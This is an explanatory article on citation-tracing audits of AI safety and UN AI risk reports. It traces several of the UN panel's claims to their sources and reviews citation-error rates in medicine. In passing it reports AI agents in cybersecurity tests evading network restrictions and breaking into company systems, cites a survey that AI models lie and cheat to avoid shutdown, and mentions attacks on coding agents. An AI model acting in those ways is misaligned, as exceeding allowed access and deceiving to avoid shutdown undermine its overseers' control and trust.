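# Citation-tracing audits of AI safety reviews and government AI risk reports

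## What is a citation-tracing audit?

A citation-tracing audit checks the evidence behind a document. An auditor picks factual statements from a survey, policy brief or official report and follows each one through its chain of references to the original data, experiment or event. The practice is older in medicine and climate science than in AI policy. Governments now work from AI reports with hundreds of references, sometimes more than a thousand, and almost nobody has traced them.

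### One claim, followed to the end

In an invented example, a think tank publishes a brief with the sentence "AI chatbots triple the success rate of phishing emails" and cites a survey of AI misuse. The survey has much the same sentence and cites a conference paper. That paper describes an experiment in which researchers sent a fake password-reset email to 200 students at one university. Half got a version written by a person, and half got one written by a particular chatbot. Eight students clicked the link in the human version, and 24 clicked the one in the chatbot's.

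The brief's sentence, together with its reference, is a *claim*: one checkable factual statement. The record of who clicked is the *primary evidence*, a term that also covers surveys, official records and first-hand accounts. The documents that lead from the claim back to the clicks form the *citation chain*, and the conference paper at the end of it, where the evidence appears first-hand, is the *root source*. An auditor working back along the chain asks four things:

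1. Does the cited source exist?
2. Does it contain what the author attributes to it?
3. Is it the root source, or did its authors take the statement from someone else?
4. Is the primary evidence any good?

In this case the survey exists and contains the sentence, but it is not the root source. Anyone who can get the documents can check those points. Judging the quality of the evidence is harder. The auditor can see that 32 clicks, one university and one chatbot are thin support for a general statement about phishing, but cannot tell from reading whether another 200 students would have behaved the same way, or whether the researchers counted the clicks correctly. Sometimes the evidence is not available to read. *Propaganda or Science*, a 2023 post about biological-weapons risk, followed a policy paper's citations and found that the best of them led to statements from the AI company Anthropic,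 based on data that nobody outside the company could see.

A citation chain can go wrong in several ways, which the phishing brief can illustrate. If the survey is about malware and has nothing on phishing, the brief contains a *quotation error*, meaning that the source exists but does not say or support what is attributed to it. If the survey was never written, the brief contains a *fabricated reference*. If the survey's figure came from an earlier edition of the brief, and neither document has any data, that is *circular citation*. The figure might also undergo *number drift*, a change in a figure, its unit, its date or its population as people repeat it. For example, "three times as many" might become "300% more", which means four times as many.

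The last kind of failure is *scope drift*, which means restating a finding about one model, sample or setting as a finding about a wider class. In the example, the experimenters tested one chatbot on students at one university, but the brief is about "AI chatbots". The drift happened between the paper and the survey, so a checker who opened only the survey would have found the brief's sentence there, nearly word for word, and passed it. This is the main reason to trace citations back to the original source instead of checking only the first one.

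A *key claim* is one that the report's conclusion depends on. If the think tank concludes that chatbot makers should have to block phishing requests, the tripling sentence is a key claim, but a sentence about how many emails people send each day probably isn't. Two auditors may also disagree about what counts as an error, such as whether "triple" is a fair rounding of 2.8, so they need a *codebook*, a set of written rules for putting each claim in a category.

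### Replication, fact-checking and systematic review

A team that replicated the phishing experiment would send new emails to new people. This would directly test the quality of the evidence, which an audit can only partly assess, but it would not examine who cited the experiment or how.

A citation auditor checks whether the evidence cited for a statement supports it. A fact-checker tries to establish whether the statement is true, and can use any helpful source, such as a newer study or a phone call to a specialist. A true statement can therefore fail a citation audit because its reference is about something else. The auditor would also pass a false statement if it accurately reported a cited experiment whose result was wrong.

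A citation-tracing auditor begins with a finished document and sees only what its writers chose to cite, so the audit can miss relevant work they left out. Systematic reviewers instead begin with a question, search for every relevant study under rules fixed in advance, and weigh what they find. *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a July 2026 post on the security blog flyingpenguin, complained that a UN panel had repeated Anthropic's account of software flaws its Mythos model had found, and had left out work by a group called AISLE, which reproduced the showcase examples with freely downloadable models. Whether or not the complaint is fair, nobody would have arrived at it by following the panel's references, because it required already knowing the literature.

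Large statistical audits superficially resemble citation-tracing audits, but they measure the gap between claims and evidence across a whole field, without following any one claim to its root source. *Frontier Lag* (2026), for example, studies how academic papers report what AI systems can do, including which model version the researchers tested and how they got it to perform. The paper compares itself to a 2024 audit of safety claims from the Center for AI Safety.

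### The documents under audit

Two official reports matter most here. The older is the International AI Safety Report, which governments asked for at the November 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. It began with an interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), from the UK's science and technology ministry, DSIT. The first full edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), came out in January 2025, with advisers nominated by thirty nations, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries). By October, the report's leaders had decided that once a year was too slow, as *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl) explains. The International AI Safety Report team published two shorter Key Updates, in October and November 2025, the second of them on risk management.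 The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), followed in February 2026.

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the International AI Safety Report, and a team of more than 30 people writes it. The UK government commissioned the 2026 edition and its AI Security Institute houses the secretariat, according to a press release from the project, but the writers have full discretion over the content. Outside specialists read early drafts. A consolidated draft then goes to the nominees of more than 30 countries and international organizations, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society groups. The 2026 reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose models the Report assesses. The writers decide which comments to act on.

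That much expert reading probably catches statements that specialists find implausible, but it is less likely to catch a plausible statement with the wrong reference. Bengio and colleagues' description of the process mentions no step at which someone opens each source and compares it with the sentence that cites it, though they thank one person for help with "quality control and formatting of citations". The 2026 edition has 1,451 references. An asterisk marks each *industry-affiliated reference*, meaning one that a for-profit AI company published or that its staff mostly wrote.

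The newer document is the *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The members first met in March 2026 and published the report in July, after one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. They wrote it themselves, with editing and drafting support from UN staff, and it represents a "broad consensus" that does not commit any member to every point. Their account of the process includes no outside review, though they plan to consult external experts more widely next. In a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), however, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the realities in the report as "on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The members are independent of governments and companies,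 but nobody else seems to have verified their work before publication.

The UN report has 386 numbered references but fewer distinct sources. One 2025 paper on machine translation in healthcare appears as numbers 74, 341 and 350. Numbers 345 and 346 have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one address must be wrong. The number of references also doesn't equal the number of claims, since the panel cites number 21 in at least five places for different things.

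Governments are the intended readers of both reports. The UK and India planned to showcase the 2026 Safety Report at India's AI Impact Summit, and the Australian government's page for the *International AI safety report 2026* offers it as scientific information for policymaking. The UN panel wrote its report for a meeting of governments in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and published it less than a week before. The page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* has the executive summary in six languages, but the full text, with the references, only in English and French. Journalists also repeat the reports' figures. *AI outpaces regulation as risks grow, report warns*, an article in the Kenyan newspaper The Standard, repeated an estimate from the Safety Report that 96 per cent of deepfake videos online are pornographic, and credited it only to "one study".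 A reader who wanted to know how old that estimate was, or who made it, would have to find the Safety Report and then the study.

Academic surveys and think-tank briefs are shorter and more numerous. Auditors check them directly and also encounter them as links in other documents' citation chains. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, for example, cites a 2024 survey of AI deception by Park and colleagues for its statement that AI models lie and cheat to avoid being shut down. An auditor has to follow at least one more citation to reach the experiments. The 2026 Safety Report likewise cites papers from RAND and the Institute for Progress, two American think tanks.

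### The evidence dilemma

Both official reports explain that their job is hard because AI systems change quickly and evidence about their effects takes time to collect. Policymakers who act early may lock in ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses the same phrase and cites the 2026 Safety Report for it (reference 21). Bengio chairs that report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the report. A minister who reads about the dilemma in both reports has therefore read the same argument twice. This does little harm, because readers can judge the reasoning for themselves, but it matters more for facts. The panel also cites the Safety Report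 to support its statement that several AI systems reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. A reader who looks up that citation finds another synthesis and has to trace the claim further.

Anyone who takes the dilemma seriously will want to use the latest evidence, which is rarely in journals. Peer review often takes longer than the time between one model and its successor, while preprints, company reports, blog posts and news stories are available within days. The 2026 Safety Report, published in February, covers evidence up to the previous December. The UN panel's July report cites a Mozilla blog post from May and an Associated Press story from 1 June.

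The panel went further in September with a short brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It covered events between May and July 2026, when AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel relied on disclosures by the two companies, an investigation by the AI evaluator METR, and wider research. According to the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it released the brief in an "advance unedited version" as world leaders gathered in New York. The panel probably had no other sources to use so soon after the events. But when a source has not been peer reviewed and the report citing it has had no outside review, a reader who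 follows the reference may be the first outsider to compare them.

### Who has done this so far

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a full citation-tracing audit of any edition of the International AI Safety Report or of the UN panel's report. The closest work in AI policy is still *Propaganda or Science*, which checked every biological-risk citation in one policy paper and concluded that none gave good evidence for that paper's conclusion. It was one person's work and covered one topic in one document. A commenter on the forum LessWrong accepted much of its argument but thought it exaggerated in places.

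The flyingpenguin post is a partial check of the UN report, written angrily by someone who also complains of not being cited. Its most useful finding is that a box on dangerous cyber capabilities takes its material on Mythos from three references (16, 17 and 72). Two are Anthropic's own pages, and the third is the Mozilla post, by a partner in the Anthropic project that one of those pages announces. The reference list supports this description of the three sources, but not the accusation that the panel's record was "frozen at 7 April", because the Mozilla post dates from May.

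Audits are probably rare in large part because they take so much work. Checking the references in the 2026 Safety Report alone would take one person about 18 working weeks at half an hour each, and half an hour is optimistic for any chain with more than one link.

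## How is a single claim traced back to its evidence?

Most of an auditor's time goes into one routine, repeated for every claim. It has six steps:

1. Isolate the claim. Copy the sentence word for word, with its page and reference number. If it has two parts that could be separately true or false, treat them as two claims. Then look for the same claim elsewhere in the document, above all in the summary, since the wording may differ.
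2. Open the cited passage. Find the exact paragraph or table that should support the claim, and note the version and date of the source. An abstract is often too short to settle the matter.
3. Compare the wording and figures. Check the number, the unit, the place, the dates and any hedge such as "estimated". If the claim has a word like "faster" or "more", find out what the comparison is with.
4. Follow the source's own citation. If its authors took the statement from somebody else, open that document and go back to step 3.
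5. Stop at first-hand evidence or a dead end. Evidence is first-hand when the authors describe data that they collected or assembled themselves. A dead end can be a private document, a broken link or a statement with no reference.
6. Record each link. Note what each document has on the point and what changed since the last one. Then write a verdict that goes no further than the documents you opened.

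An auditor shouldn't decide that a claim is wrong before step 3. Claims that look doubtful but turn out to be fine need as full a record as the failures do. Otherwise readers will think worse of the document than it deserves.

The four claims below come from the UN panel's *Preliminary Report*. They are not a random sample, so they can't show how often its references fail. Three of them appear in the executive summary, which has no reference numbers, so tracing them starts with finding the matching sentence in the body.

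### ChatGPT's first 100 million users

On page 11, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI illustrates how quickly people have taken up AI by saying that ChatGPT "reached 100 million users in two months". It cites reference 3, the Reuters story *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023), which reported that ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, two months after its launch.

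The number and the two-month period match the Reuters article, but the panel dropped "estimated" and "monthly active". Omitting "estimated" matters more, because Reuters didn't count the users itself. Hu took the estimate from a research note by the Swiss bank UBS, whose analysts used data from Similarweb, a company that estimates website traffic.

The next link is the UBS note, which this trace reaches only through press accounts. Fortune (2023) reports "more than 100 million" monthly active users. *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says* (Wodecki, 2023) gives 123 million, and its publication got the note from UBS. The article calls them "monthly active users" in its first paragraph and "monthly unique visitors" further down. The two measures differ because somebody who opens the site out of curiosity and leaves is still a visitor, and a person with a phone and a laptop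 may count as two.

UBS also estimated about 13 million unique visitors a day. Multiplying that by 31 days and dividing by 123 million suggests the average visitor came on about three days in January, which is plausible for a new website that people were trying out.

The chain ends at Similarweb. *ChatGPT Tops 25 Million Daily Visits*, which Carr wrote for the company, puts the busiest day, 31 January, at 28 million visits from 15.7 million unique visitors. Carr cites UBS for the 100 million users, and UBS cites Similarweb for the traffic, but the citation isn't circular because Similarweb has its own data. Those data are not a direct count, since a disclaimer on the page says they include "estimations and extrapolations" from other companies' data. The page is also inconsistent about units, with 25 million daily visits in the headline and 25 million daily visitors in the takeaways below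 it.

OpenAI would have better numbers than Similarweb, but a citation auditor can stop at Similarweb. A fact-checker would probably go next to *How People Use ChatGPT*, a later study that documents the product's growth from its launch to July 2025.

| Link | What it has |
|---|---|
| Body, page 11, reference 3 | 100 million users in two months |
| Hu | An estimated 100 million monthly active users in January 2023, from UBS |
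| UBS note, as reported by Wodecki | An estimated 123 million monthly unique visitors |
| Carr | Similarweb's estimates of daily website traffic |
| Verdict | Supported as an estimate. The panel turned estimated website visitors into plain "users", as the press had partly done already. |

This claim holds up. UBS's estimate was well above 100 million, which leaves room for error, and the panel's sentence is a fair summary, though it should have kept "an estimated". The panel's comparison is weaker because it sets the figure beside the 15 years the web took to reach a billion users, a target ten times as large. Hu's story gives comparisons at 100 million users, which TikTok took about nine months to reach and Instagram two and a half years.

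### New jobs since 1940, or 1945

In the executive summary, on page 9, the panel argues that technology can create jobs, and adds that "over 60% of jobs in 2018 compared to 1945 are new". The matching sentence is on page 33, with a citation to reference 211. There, "roughly 60%" of employment in the United States in 2018 was in jobs that did not exist in 1940. The summary version has a different year, has "over" instead of "roughly", and omits the country.

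Reference 211 leads to the original source, *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024), an article in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. *New Frontiers* estimates that "roughly 60%" of American work in 2018 was in job titles added since 1940. The body of the UN report is right on all three points, but the summary gets two wrong and omits the third. An earlier draft of *New Frontiers* (Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller, 2021) doesn't explain the difference, because it also starts from 1940 and uses American data. The summary's date of 1945 is probably a slip, unless it comes from a source that the panel doesn't name.

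The phrase "jobs that did not exist" is stronger than what Autor and colleagues measured. The US Census Bureau keeps an index of job titles, which its staff use to classify what people write on census forms. When staff repeatedly find a title that doesn't fit the index, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add. The economists compared successive editions of the index and kept the additions that plausibly described new work. They left out "software applications developer", for instance, because "software developer" was already there.

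A job can therefore exist long before its title enters the index. "Sommelier" was added in 2010 and "mental-health counselor" in 1970, though the authors acknowledge that people did both jobs earlier. "Airplane designer" appeared in the 1950 edition, four decades after the Wright brothers listed themselves in the census as inventors of aeroplanes. All three titles count as new since 1940.

The number of workers in new jobs is also an estimate, because the Census Bureau doesn't publish how many people hold each detailed title. The economists based it on the share of titles that are new. If 60 of the 100 titles in an occupation are new, they assign 60% of its workers to new work. They checked this method against the 1940 census, for which they had people's own job descriptions. Occupations with a larger share of new titles did have more workers in those titles, but the increase was less than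 one for one, so the method may overstate new work where new titles are common. But they consider their list of new titles somewhat conservative, because the typical new title entered the index around or shortly before its peak use in books. They describe the employment figures as approximate.

| Link | Share | Place and years | What counts as new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary, page 9 | "over 60%" | No country, 2018 against 1945 | Jobs |
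| Body, page 33, reference 211 | "roughly 60%" | United States, 2018 against 1940 | Jobs that did not exist |
| Autor and colleagues | "roughly 60%" | United States, 2018 against 1940 | Job titles added to a census index |
| Verdict | Body supported, summary altered | The summary has number drift in the year and scope drift in the country | Both versions are looser than the source |

The missing country matters because the readers are governments from all over the world, while the wrong year and the word "over" hardly matter. Just before the sentence on page 33, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns that evidence about AI and work comes mostly from rich economies and may not apply elsewhere. A minister who reads only the summary sees neither this warning nor the words "United States". The panel publishes the summary as a separate file, so many people will probably read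 nothing else.

The panel's summary also uses the 60% figure as evidence that technology creates jobs, but the figure covers new work from every cause, so a policymaker can't read it as the share of jobs that technology created. Some of the new titles, such as "wind turbine technician", do come from technology, but Autor and colleagues point out that many, including "tattooer" and "conference planner", have no immediate origin in it. They found that inventions which improve what workers produce lead to new kinds of work, while inventions which take over workers' tasks do not.

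### A tenfold gain in self-driving laboratories

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses an experiment, automated equipment runs it, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. The UN summary also claims on page 9 that "agentic AI systems" in self-driving chemistry labs have shown more than a tenfold increase in the speed of materials discovery.

The claim appears twice in the body, on page 23 (reference 115) and page 31 (reference 178). In both places the tenfold gain is in "data throughput", the amount of data the laboratory collects in a given time, so the summary uses a different measure from the body. Both references are to the same 2025 paper in *Nature Chemical Engineering* by Delgado-Licona and colleagues, from Milad Abolhasani's group at North Carolina State University.

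The group changed how the laboratory takes measurements. The older method pumps chemicals through a small channel, waits until the reaction settles, measures that sample, and starts again with a new recipe. The new method changes the conditions while the liquid keeps flowing and takes a reading every half second. Software then works out what a settled reaction would have looked like at each point. According to Labcompare's *Study*, a trade-press item about the paper, the new method produced at least ten times more data than self-driving labs using the older one.

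*Intelligent Flow Chemistry*, a thesis by Alsaiari, one of the paper's authors, fits that account. It presents limited data throughput as the problem that the new method should solve. Its abstract reports a gain of more than an order of magnitude in "data acquisition efficiency" in tests on one kind of material, quantum dots (tiny crystals) made of cadmium selenide.

The researchers think their method speeds up discovery. In a press release from NC State (2025), Abolhasani counts speed and lower chemical use among its benefits, and the release reports that the system found the best candidates on its first try after training. But the factor of ten refers to the amount of data. Readings taken half a second apart are probably much alike, so collecting ten times as many doesn't necessarily mean finding a good material ten times sooner.

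The comparison is also misdescribed, this time in the body of the report too. Both sides of it were automated, and the gain came from a better way of running the chemicals through the equipment. But on page 23 the panel introduces the figure with the words "automating experimentation", which suggests that automation produced the gain. The result can't show how much faster a self-driving lab is than a human chemist.

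| Link | What increased tenfold | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|
| Summary, page 9 | Speed of materials discovery | Not stated |
| Body, pages 23 and 31, references 115 and 178 | Data throughput | Not stated, though page 23 implies laboratories without automation |
| Delgado-Licona and colleagues, as described by Labcompare and in *Intelligent Flow Chemistry* | Amount of data collected | Self-driving labs with the older method |
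| Verdict | Body supported on the measure, summary not supported | The baseline was lost on the way |

The verdict is based on descriptions of the paper, and those descriptions agree about what increased. An auditor would need the paper's methods section to find the exact factor of the increase or the conditions under which the group measured it.

The summary gives the laboratory example and one other, on literature screening, and concludes that AI agents "therefore carry significant implications across all industries". That conclusion has other support, including the rapid growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, so the laboratory claim is probably not a key claim. It is still poor evidence about agents. The panel cites the same experiment on page 31 in a section about the benefits of "task-specific AI", which is roughly the opposite category.

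### Screening the literature

The other example is also on page 9, where the panel writes that AI-assisted literature screening "may have reduced workloads by roughly 60% in some research settings". The panel restates this on page 23, writing that AI assistance "can cut literature-screening workloads by roughly 60% in some settings" and citing reference 114.

The summary's wording is more cautious here than the body's, with "may have reduced" in place of "can cut". It keeps the figure, the "roughly" and the "some settings". But the body makes clear that the saving is in screening workloads, while a hurried reader of the summary could take it to cover the researchers' whole workload. Screening is the stage of a systematic review when researchers discard irrelevant search results. They still have to read the remaining studies, extract the data and write the review. If screening took 100 hours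 of a 1,000-hour project, a 60% cut would save 60 hours, or 6% of the total.

Reference 114 is a 2024 article by Chan and colleagues in the *Journal of Dentistry*. Citing a dentistry journal for a statement about research in general is not a reason to mark the claim as wrong. Dental researchers also write systematic reviews, the article's title is about how efficiently AI screens articles for such reviews, and the panel limited its claim to some settings.

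| Link | What it has |
|---|---|
| Summary, page 9 | AI screening "may have reduced workloads" by roughly 60% in some research settings |
| Body, page 23, reference 114 | AI assistance "can cut literature-screening workloads" by roughly 60% in some settings |
| Chan and colleagues | Relevant subject, judging by the title |
| Verdict | The two versions agree on the figure. No verdict on whether the article supports it. |

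The trace stops at the reference, so the auditor should record the claim as "not assessed". The title fits the claim and the journal is unexpected, but neither is enough to mark the claim as supported or unsupported. To finish the trace, an auditor would need to know whether the 60% refers to hours or to the number of articles that nobody had to read, and how many reviews it comes from. The auditor should also look for the number of relevant studies the software missed, because software can reduce the screening workload by wrongly discarding relevant studies.

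### Counting the references

The laboratory paper appears twice in the UN panel's reference list, under different numbers, which is a common problem in that list. A reader who sees the tenfold figure cited to reference 115 on page 23 and to reference 178 on page 31 could reasonably think that two studies had found it. The list also has duplicate entries for the sources of the 84% success rate for attacks on AI coding agents (references 111 and 223) and the estimate that one in four chatbot conversations concerns health (9 and 183).

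Other works that appear twice include an article on sycophantic AI (entries 130 and 131), one on delusions and chatbots (132 and 146), a trial of an AI tool for health workers (93 and 180) and a review of digital farming technology (100 and 179). Among the 386 entries, 38 works appear more than once. Thirty-four appear twice, three appear three times, and a Council of Europe guidance note on generative AI appears four times. Without the 43 repeat entries, the list has 343 works.

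Even that number depends on what counts as the same work. References 205 and 218 have the same title and authors but different publishers. References 6 and 11 are a blog post and a conference paper that appear to describe the same study. References 195 and 356 look like the journal version and an earlier working paper of a single study. Merging these three pairs would reduce the total to 340. An auditor can defend either number if they write down the rule before counting.

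A program that looks for duplicates by matching DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to articles, would catch only two of the seven pairs above, the one on sycophantic AI and the one on attacks on coding agents. In each of the other pairs, at least one entry has no DOI. Matching titles catches all seven if the program ignores capitals and stray punctuation, but it would still miss the two entries for a UN trade and development report (67 and 271), which have different subtitles.

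The duplicates probably arose because panel members compiled references for separate sections and somebody then combined the lists. They are harmless to a reader who only wants to find a source, but they distort an auditor's counts. If the panel had misread the Council of Europe note, which is listed four times, an auditor counting entries would record four bad references for one misread document. An auditor who drew entries at random would also be four times as likely to pick that note as a work listed once.

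However, only the list of works should be merged. Each claim still needs its own check, because a source can support one statement and not another. The panel cites the trial for health workers as reference 93 when it writes that AI can help front-line staff with tasks such as documentation. It cites the same trial as reference 180 when it writes that AI for diagnosis fits within existing regulations. The title describes a trial of "ambient artificial intelligence" to improve practitioners' well-being, which sounds closer to the first statement than to the second, but an auditor has to read the trial report to tell whether it supports both.

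## How often do citations fail to support the claims attached to them?

In medical journals, about one citation in six is wrong in some way, and about one in twelve doesn't support its claim at all. Nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for AI policy reports. The best evidence comes from medicine, where researchers have counted quotation errors since 1985.

### The measured rates

*Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) pooled 28 earlier studies of medical citations, and *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) brought the total to 46. Outside medicine, *Quotation Errors in General Science Journals* (Smith and Cumberledge, 2020) checked a random sample of citations from high-impact journals.

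In both medical reviews, an error is major when the source does not agree with the claim at all. For example, one paper stated that immediate memory span is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, but cited sources that never mentioned the condition. A minor error leaves the claim mostly correct, such as writing "42 patients" when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients. Smith and Cumberledge instead called a citation "unsubstantiated" if the source didn't support the statement, and labeled partial failures separately.

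| Review | Sample | Any error | Major error | Trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jergas and Baethge | 28 studies, 7,321 references | 25.4% (19.5–32.4) | 11.9% (8.4–16.6) | None |
| Baethge and Jergas | 46 studies, 32,074 quotations | 16.9% (14.1–20.0) | 8.0% (6.4–10.0) | None |
| Smith and Cumberledge | 250 citations | 25% (about 20–31) | 8.5% "unsubstantiated" | One sample, so no trend |

The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals. The one for Smith and Cumberledge is a rough calculation from their sample size.

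Citation error rates in medical papers have been flat since the 1980s. The 2015 review reported a higher rate than the 2025 review because the two used different denominators. Authors often cite the same reference several times, so a paper with 100 references might contain 156 citations. If 25 of those citations are wrong, the error rate is 25% of references but only 16% of citations. Most of the older studies reported only the number of references, so Baethge and Jergas estimated the number of citations for the 2025 review. When they applied the same method to their original 28 studies, the 2015 rate of 25.4% became 17.0%.

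The correction may have been too large. Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of citations for 22 studies, using an average of 1.56 per reference. The error rate was 12.7% in those studies and 21.5% in the 24 that needed no estimate. Undoing the correction by multiplying 12.7% by 1.56 gives 19.8%, which is much closer to 21.5%. Perhaps many of the 22 teams had checked only one citation per reference, in which case their figures needed no correction and the true rate is nearer one in five. Baethge and Jergas also think their own figures are more likely too low than too high.

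The 25% for general science needs a different adjustment. Times Higher Education broke it down into 8.5% of citations that were unsubstantiated, 3.6% that were partly unsubstantiated, and 12.9% that were "impossible to substantiate". The last group included papers whose authors wrote that they had used an earlier paper's methods, when a reader couldn't tell whether they had followed those methods in full. That is a fair complaint about scientific writing, but it isn't evidence that the source fails to support the claim. Without that group, about 14% of the remaining citations were faulty, which is much closer to the medical figure.

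Smith and Cumberledge later checked citations in five leading history journals with a third researcher. Of those citations, 24.27% did not substantiate the statements they were attached to, according to The College Fix's *Nearly 1 in 4 history journal citations are inaccurate*.

### Why the rates differ so much

Error rates vary widely around the averages. Individual studies in the 2015 review found errors in anywhere from 6.7% to 83% of references. Outside medicine, *Cognitive biases and research miscitations* (2025) also reports a high rate, 44.8%, in a review of more than 1,400 papers. Much of the variation comes from what the researchers decided to count, though some authors are also more careless than others.

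In a hypothetical example, two auditors check the same 100 citations and agree completely about what the sources contain. The strict auditor requires each citation to lead directly to first-hand evidence for the whole claim. The lenient auditor objects only if the source contradicts the claim or has nothing to support it.

| What the source has | Citations | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
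| Full first-hand support | 70 | Correct | Correct |
| Support for a narrower claim | 14 | Error | Correct |
| A slightly different figure or date | 4 | Error | Correct |
| An accurate report of somebody else's finding | 6 | Error | Correct |
| The right topic, but nothing on the claim | 4 | Error | Error |
| The opposite of the claim | 2 | Error | Error |
| **Error rate** | **100** | **30%** | **6%** |

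Both auditors are correct, and a headline writer could honestly report either that nearly a third of the citations are wrong or that 94% of them are fine.

The 14 partially supported citations make the most difference here, and partial support makes the most difference in real data too. In *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?*, Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield (2025) asked 2,648 researchers about a real citation of their own work. Only 8.1% said their article contradicted the statement or was unrelated to it, but another 29.5% said it partly supported the statement. Separately, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate. The error rate is therefore 8%, 17% or 38%, depending on which answers count as errors. The team chose 16.6% as the best match for earlier studies. Among respondents who thought the citation oversimplified their work, 43.7% still considered it appropriate.

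The survey's obvious weakness is that only about 2% of the almost 128,000 people invited replied. The team blames spam filters for much of this. People with a grievance may also have been more likely to answer.

Indirect citation, the six in the table, means citing a source such as a review article for a result it took from someone else's experiment. Researchers disagree about whether this is an error. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, looked at 15 medical studies and found that four counted indirect citations as errors, four reported them separately and seven didn't report them. Mogull excluded them wherever the data allowed, divided by citations instead of references, and got an error rate of 14.5% (10.5–18.6), with indirect citations at a further 10.4%. It makes sense for a citation-tracing audit to count indirect citations separately from errors,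 because an indirect citation can still lead to good evidence.

Counting by claim instead of by citation can change the rate again. Suppose each of the six worst citations in the table shares its sentence with another reference that does support the claim. The lenient auditor's rate would then be 6% by citation but zero by claim. AI reports often have several references after one sentence, so an auditor has to decide in advance whether one supporting reference is enough.

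Coders differ even with all this written down. In seven studies from the 2025 medical review, their agreement averaged a respectable 0.73 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the one study in the 2015 review that separated the two grades of error found a kappa of only 0.26 for minor ones. Coders can mostly agree that a paper has nothing to do with the sentence citing it, but find it much harder to agree on when a simplification becomes an error.

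The UN panel's summary claim about self-driving laboratories turned a tenfold gain in data into a tenfold gain in the speed of discovery. *Understanding before verifying* (2026), a paper on automated citation checking, has a codebook with two plausible labels for this. One is "partially supported", a minor error in which the claim has some basis in the source but goes beyond it. The claim could also be labeled "peripheral", a major error, because the source covers a related topic without stating the claim. "Peripheral" seems better, but a colleague could reasonably disagree.

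### The 1980 letter on opioid addiction

The best-known quotation error in medicine began with a five-sentence letter that Jane Porter and Hershel Jick, of Boston University's medical center, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. According to a BMJ editorial by Becker, they reported a low rate of addiction among 39,946 hospital inpatients, about a third of whom received narcotics. They concluded that addiction "is rare in medical patients with no history of addiction", as quoted by Becker's Hospital Review.

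The letter covered hospital patients, mostly on short stays, and had no information about people who take opioids at home for months because of a bad back. David Juurlink of the University of Toronto later pointed out, in a story carried by Newser, that hospital databases in 1980 could not show who became addicted after going home.

Leung and colleagues, a team led by Juurlink, found 608 citations of the letter between its publication and 30 March 2017. Two reviewers independently judged how each article had portrayed the letter's conclusions. Citations more than doubled in 1996, around the time the painkiller OxyContin came onto the market, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *A cautionary tale*.

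The team's two main results measure different things:

- 439 of the 608 articles (72%) cited the letter as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, a count that Inverse reported.
- 491 of them (81%) left out that the patients were in hospital, as The Washington Times (2017) reported.

An author could accurately cite the letter for a low rate of addiction among inpatients, so the 439 articles aren't necessarily all wrong. The overlap between the two groups is stronger evidence of a problem. The groups add up to 930, which is 322 more than the total of 608 articles, so at least 322 articles must be in both. Between 322 and 439 articles therefore used the letter as evidence that addiction is rare without telling readers that it was about hospital patients. Some went much further. One article that CBS News quoted described a group of pain patients as "literally at no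 risk for addiction".

BuzzFeed News' *How 2 Science Papers From The '80s Helped Spark The Opioid Crisis* then misquoted the study of quotation errors, reporting that authors had cited the letter to justify using these drugs about 80% of the time. That figure was for citations that left out the hospital setting. The figure for citations that used the letter as evidence was 72%.

In 2017, 37 years after the letter appeared, the journal published the team's analysis and an editor's note on the letter. The note warned that authors had "heavily and uncritically cited" the letter as evidence that addiction is rare with opioid therapy. Becker calls the note unprecedented. Jick, who had earlier testified for the government in a lawsuit about the marketing of painkillers, told reporters of being "essentially mortified" at what drug companies had done with the letter.

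WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* quotes the researchers as saying they believe the citations contributed to the opioid crisis by easing doctors' worries about addiction. This is plausible, but a count of citations can't establish it. The jump in citations in 1996 suggests that some of them resulted from the marketing of a new drug, which created demand for a reassuring reference.

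The letter also shows a problem with how errors are usually graded. Leaving out the hospital setting is scope drift, and many medical codebooks class overgeneralization as a minor error. One of Mogull's examples of a minor error is a paper that reported no link between vitamin A levels and cancer, citing a source that had studied only breast cancer. A coder could defensibly put many of the 491 articles in the same category. The "minor" grade reflects how far a claim departs from its source and has little to do with the consequences of believing it. In a 2020 study of psychiatric papers, summarized by Baethge and Jergas, 21% of the wrong quotations were highly important to the citing paper's message and only 5% were negligible.

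### What carries over to AI reports

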